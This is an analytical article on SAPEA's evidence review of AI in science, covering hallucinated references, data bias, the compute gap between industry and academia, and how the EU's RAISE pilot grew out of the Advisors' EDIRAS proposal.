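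The European code of conduct that SAPEA quotes defines fabrication as making up results and recording them as if they were real. An author who fails to check a reference hasn't fabricated results, but has cited a work without reading it. This is bad practice whether or not a machine supplied the reference. Software that looks up every title could catch much of it before publication.

Invented references are also the easiest kind of fabrication to count, because it is easy to check whether a title exists. None of these audits measures invented data, which could do far more harm. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real papers for claims the papers don't make is more common than inventing references. SAPEA's own report seems to do this when it cites a 2021 paper by Offert and Bell, on bias in machine vision, for a statement about how students can falsify information.

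Evidence on mass-produced papers has improved too. Richardson and colleagues estimated in *PNAS* in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, a trend that began before ChatGPT. In *PLOS Biology* the same year, Suchak and colleagues examined papers that each used NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health, to link one factor to one disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many of these papers may use real data and have real authors. But with enough factors and diseases to pair up, some links will appear by chance, and the team found that the papers did not account for this. AI tools make such papers quicker to write, although we can't tell from the count alone how many authors used them.

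### Three kinds of bias

SAPEA finds, again with "little uncertainty", that AI systems reflect social and cultural bias in their training data and can also produce new forms of it. The report discusses three problems that need different remedies.

The most familiar problem is unrepresentative data. A model may do badly on people or places that were missing from its training data. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of models trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays, which did not work well on another's because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. More varied data can reduce this problem.

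It may not help with what Offert and Bell call perceptual bias, which comes from the way a machine vision system represents images. For example, a system that recognises objects mainly by texture could miss similarities of shape that are obvious to an art historian, no matter how many paintings it had trained on.

The third problem, which SAPEA takes from a 2021 paper by McDermott and colleagues, is that many researchers use the same few public datasets because health data are private. Their models can fit those datasets so closely that they work poorly on other data. This can happen even when the data contain no prejudice, and the remedy is to test models on patients from other sources.

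Much of SAPEA's other evidence concerns decisions about hiring, housing, education and court cases. It is good evidence that AI can discriminate, but little help in estimating how often bias distorts scientific results. SAPEA acknowledges that nobody had systematically studied whether researchers who use AI think critically about bias in their data and results, which is a large gap for a report about AI in science.

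Zhao and colleagues have since provided some of the missing evidence. When an invented reference named a real scientist, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than scientists named in comparable real references. The names were also more often male, by 6.4 percentage points, though the team calls its evidence on gender only suggestive. The real references in the same papers also tended to be by prominent scientists. If chatbots suggested many of those references too, they are directing credit to scientists who already receive a lot of it.

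The team matched papers by field, date and number of references when it compared the real references, but not by the authors' experience, which weakens the comparison. Authors who cite invented works tend to be less experienced, and inexperienced authors may cite famous names anyway. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a 2024 experiment that avoids this problem because the language models chose the references themselves. Researchers removed the citations from 166 machine-learning papers and asked three models to suggest the missing references. Where the suggested works existed, their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers had cited.

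## What did the report propose, and what did the EU do with it?

SAPEA offers five policy options. The most ambitious is a public centre that would give academics the computing power and data they lack. The Advisors took up this idea and redesigned it. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), with many of the same features. A year later RAISE had funding, websites and working groups, but part of its promised computing power depended on a stalled plan for new data centres.

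### The gap between companies and public research

SAPEA treats unequal resources as the main obstacle to faster uptake of AI in science. Universities released most of the significant machine-learning systems until 2014, but in 2022 companies released 32 and universities 3, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Many of SAPEA's other figures come from a 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. They found that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

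The spending figures are more dramatic but less useful. Industry spent an estimated $340 billion on AI in 2021, and the European Commission $1.2 billion. The first figure is global, while the second covers a single institution and leaves out national governments, which provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU, according to the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025). SAPEA also cites a Commission study that attributed 68% of AI investment in 2020 to the private sector and 32% to the public sector. SAPEA doesn't explain why this ratio is about two to one when the 2021 figures give nearly 300 to one. Companies clearly spent more, but it is hard to tell from these figures how much more.

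The gap has since widened. Stanford's 2025 AI Index attributes nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% the year before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 machines and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The European Commission cites this study for its estimate that the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the US and 15% for China.

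Most of these figures are about building the largest models, which few scientists need to do. A biologist who wants to sort microscope images needs a modest amount of computing time and someone to help with the software. The evidence from Canada is more relevant to that biologist. Demand for AI chips on the country's research computing platform grew 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years the supply met only 20% of it. In the Commission's consultations for the 2025 strategy, researchers across the EU also reported trouble getting enough computing power or using it effectively.

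### Closed models and "code capture"

SAPEA also worries that scientists who can't build their own models will depend on companies that keep theirs secret. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, for example, it offered access only through an online service. Researchers could send the model text and read the replies, but they couldn't inspect it or build on it. A scientist who uses such a model can't fully describe the method in a paper, and reviewers can't examine the tool. If the company changes or withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the work.

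Open models solve part of this problem because researchers can keep a copy and run it again later. SAPEA notes that one platform had over 1,000 open-source language models available in 2023. But developers often release a model without its training data, so leakage may still go undetected.

To support Rikap's claim that large technology firms take more knowledge from academia than they give back, SAPEA says the firms work with university researchers without sharing ownership of the resulting patents, and profit from code that volunteers write for free. Its measure of the second practice, "code capture", comes from Rikap and Lundvall. They calculate the share of contributors from outside the company to its projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For Google's TensorFlow, a toolkit for building AI systems, the table lists 9,300 contributors, including 5,500 from the company,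 which leaves 3,800 outsiders, or 41%. The share is 59% for Microsoft's VS Code and 83% for Facebook's React Native.

The subtraction is probably invalid. According to the table's headings, the 9,300 people contributed to TensorFlow, but the 5,500 are contributors "on GitHub". GitHub's 2018 statistics also give 5,500 as the number of Google employees who contributed to any open-source project. Many of them presumably never worked on TensorFlow, so the share of outsiders was likely well above 41%.

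Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of whether the exchange was unfair. It would count a corrected typo the same as a year's work, and some of the outsiders may have been paid by other companies. It would also leave out what outsiders get in return. TensorFlow is free, and SAPEA itself describes open-source software as the one resource for AI that academia and industry share on equal terms. The count also doesn't separate academics from other programmers, so it can't support the claim about universities.

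### The five options

The Advisors responded to SAPEA's options in a Scientific Opinion with the same title as the report, dated 27 March 2024. The Opinion contains four broad recommendations, divided into 18 more specific ones.

| Subject | SAPEA's option | The Advisors' version |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and data | A publicly funded AI research centre | Kept, as a network of sites with a separate funding council |
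| Research practice | Guidelines and benchmarks for using AI | Kept, mainly as updates to existing guidelines and new data standards |
| Skills | Training, and better careers for young AI researchers | Kept, with new doctoral schools |
| Publishing | Public ranking of journals by rigour and integrity | Dropped |
| Threats to society | An institute to monitor AI's dangers | Narrowed to a unit that monitors AI in research |

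SAPEA's guidelines would address problems such as data leakage, and the EU could require grant recipients to follow them. The journal ranking was meant to expose predatory journals and replace impact factors, which are based on citation counts. SAPEA suggests that Europe's academy networks might run it. A ranking could help authors avoid bad journals, but the academies' members publish in the journals they would be judging, and SAPEA doesn't discuss this conflict of interest.

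The proposed monitoring institute would track threats to security, democracy and the environment, and support negotiations on binding limits on military AI. This remit goes well beyond AI in science, the subject SAPEA had set itself. The Advisors had good reason to narrow the remit, particularly as the EU was already setting up an AI Office for AI in general.

SAPEA acknowledges that it did not review studies of whether measures like these work, and it calls the options "starting points" that need more research. It also says that earlier large European science projects have had mixed success, and suggests that the Commission find out why before building another.

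The Advisors dropped some of this caution in their Opinion. SAPEA describes the research centre as one possible way forward, but the Advisors cite SAPEA in writing that "evidence suggests" it. SAPEA found that AI tools could help paper mills, while the Advisors write that evidence shows this is already happening. The Advisors also call for mandatory digital watermarks on data produced with AI, although SAPEA had warned that people can forge watermarks to make human writing look machine-made.

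### EDIRAS and the "CERN for AI"

The Advisors called their version of the centre the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). They copied most of SAPEA's specification: massive computing power, cloud storage, a collection of carefully prepared datasets, and a unit for research standards and training. They mainly changed the centre's structure and purpose.

SAPEA had left open whether to build one site or several. The Advisors chose a network that could add new sites as needs changed. They also put less emphasis on building alternatives to commercial AI and more on helping scientists who use AI, especially in fields where it is still rare. A European AI in Science Council would provide flexible funding. The change in emphasis seems a better answer to the Commission's question about uptake, but it does less to reduce dependence on companies' models.

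The choice of a network was contentious. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, had campaigned since 2018 for a central hub modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Supporters of a hub argue that scattered groups can't match the concentration of talent and equipment at a leading company. The Advisors reply that a big science project needs a single site only if it depends on a single physical instrument, as CERN does with its accelerator. Their reply is convincing for most uses of AI in science, since researchers can run models remotely, but less so for training the largest models, which requires very many chips working closely together.

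Another difficulty is that neither SAPEA nor the Advisors estimated what their proposal would cost, so it is hard to judge whether the money would do more good in ordinary research grants. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2024 that a "CERN for AI" would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. That institution would develop frontier AI, so EDIRAS could be much cheaper.

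The European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission in May 2024 for failing to coordinate its AI plans effectively with those of member states. A new institute could improve coordination, but it could also make it harder by adding another body. Notes from a June 2026 meeting, published by the Czech agency DZS (2026), describe a study that counted around 70 EU initiatives related to AI since 2015. Most dated from 2024 and 2025, and many were still being built up.

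### From advice to policy

The Advisors handed the Opinion and the report to the Commission on 15 April 2024. That July, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Its name and purpose resemble the Advisors' proposals, but the idea of a CERN for AI was already circulating, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the Advisors were the source of her plan.

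On 23 May 2025, national ministers in the Council of the EU approved *Towards an EU Strategy on Artificial Intelligence in Science*. They formally took note of SAPEA's report and called for better access to computing, more training, and monitoring of AI's effects on science. One passage, on the EU's lack of a dedicated policy for AI in science, is almost identical to a sentence in the Opinion. The Council says such a policy "should" connect existing initiatives, where the Opinion says "could". Either the Council's drafters used the Opinion or both texts drew on an earlier document.

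The Commission published its strategy on 8 October 2025. The first footnote cites SAPEA's report to support a statement that AI is changing research. In a later footnote, the Commission says the Scientific Advice Mechanism's recommendations informed the strategy. That footnote is the clearest evidence of influence, but it doesn't identify which recommendations the Commission used. The strategy's description of RAISE doesn't mention EDIRAS.

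RAISE still has much in common with EDIRAS. The Commission calls it a "virtual European institute" that pools computing power, data, talent and research funding. Networks of leading researchers in particular fields, such as materials science, would share these resources. Like the Advisors, the Commission wants to spread the use of AI across disciplines and train doctoral students. Unlike EDIRAS as the Advisors described it, RAISE gives equal weight to research that advances AI itself, which brings it closer to SAPEA's original proposal.

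Other parts of the strategy came wholly or partly from other sources. The Commission credits the Heitor report, a 2024 review of EU research policy, for its plan to monitor AI uptake, although the Advisors had also proposed monitoring. Its guidelines on generative AI in research already existed when SAPEA's report came out, so later revisions can't simply be credited to SAPEA. The strategy doesn't propose a journal ranking.

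The report and Opinion probably helped put AI in science on the EU's agenda and gave officials a design to work from. But the Commission had asked for advice on speeding up the use of AI, so it was already inclined to act. It might well have created something like RAISE without either document.

### RAISE in late 2026

The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025. Its strategy had put the budget at €108 million, while ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025) reported €107 million. The Commission also planned to spend up to €600 million to give scientists and startups access to computing. According to Digital Watch's *EU strengthens AI in science with new strategy*, the Commission aimed to double its annual investment in AI to more than €3 billion.

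The €600 million was for access to AI gigafactories, very large data centres that the EU, national governments and companies would pay for together. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the plan had stalled by November 2026. RAISE can still use the smaller AI Factories, which the EU is building around public supercomputers. The Commission expected these to more than triple the AI capacity of its supercomputing network. Some EU-funded research projects get priority there without a second round of peer review. This access could help many ordinary users of AI, but it won't let universities compete with the largest companies.

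By then, RAISE mostly offered researchers information and contacts. On 15 October 2026 it launched the RAISE Hub, which EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes as a single place to find people, data, computing power and expertise. A discussion forum and an observatory opened alongside it. The Hub includes a registry of good practices, one of which lets researchers analyse images with AI without powerful computers of their own. Chiang Jurado (2026) writes in *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy* that RAISE was still focused on learning what researchers needed.

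RAISE's work on research standards was also at an early stage. The working group described in its *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* aimed to set common principles for transparency and reproducibility, and was asking how to build validation into research. Meanwhile, the Commission had published its most extensive revision yet of the guidelines on generative AI.

RAISE has no guaranteed long-term budget or settled governance. The strategy provided for a secretariat and an academic advisory board, but set 2028 as the date for a partnership with member states and the private sector. The European Commission said in *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* that it would develop RAISE further under the EU budget for 2028–2034. Ministers were still discussing the research part of that budget in February 2026, according to CZELO's *Read the conclusions from the February Competitiveness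 Council* (2026).

Companies have offered to supply some of what public funding doesn't. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the publisher Elsevier among the first to pledge contributions to RAISE. These can include computing power, data, training and access to advanced models. Mistral and CERN also plan to build a large AI model for physics together.

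Donors must show that their support goes beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the pledges every year. But free access to a closed model doesn't make the model easier to inspect, and researchers who build their work around it may find it hard to switch to another. SAPEA wanted a public centre partly to avoid that dependence. Donated chips or open datasets would fit its proposal much better.
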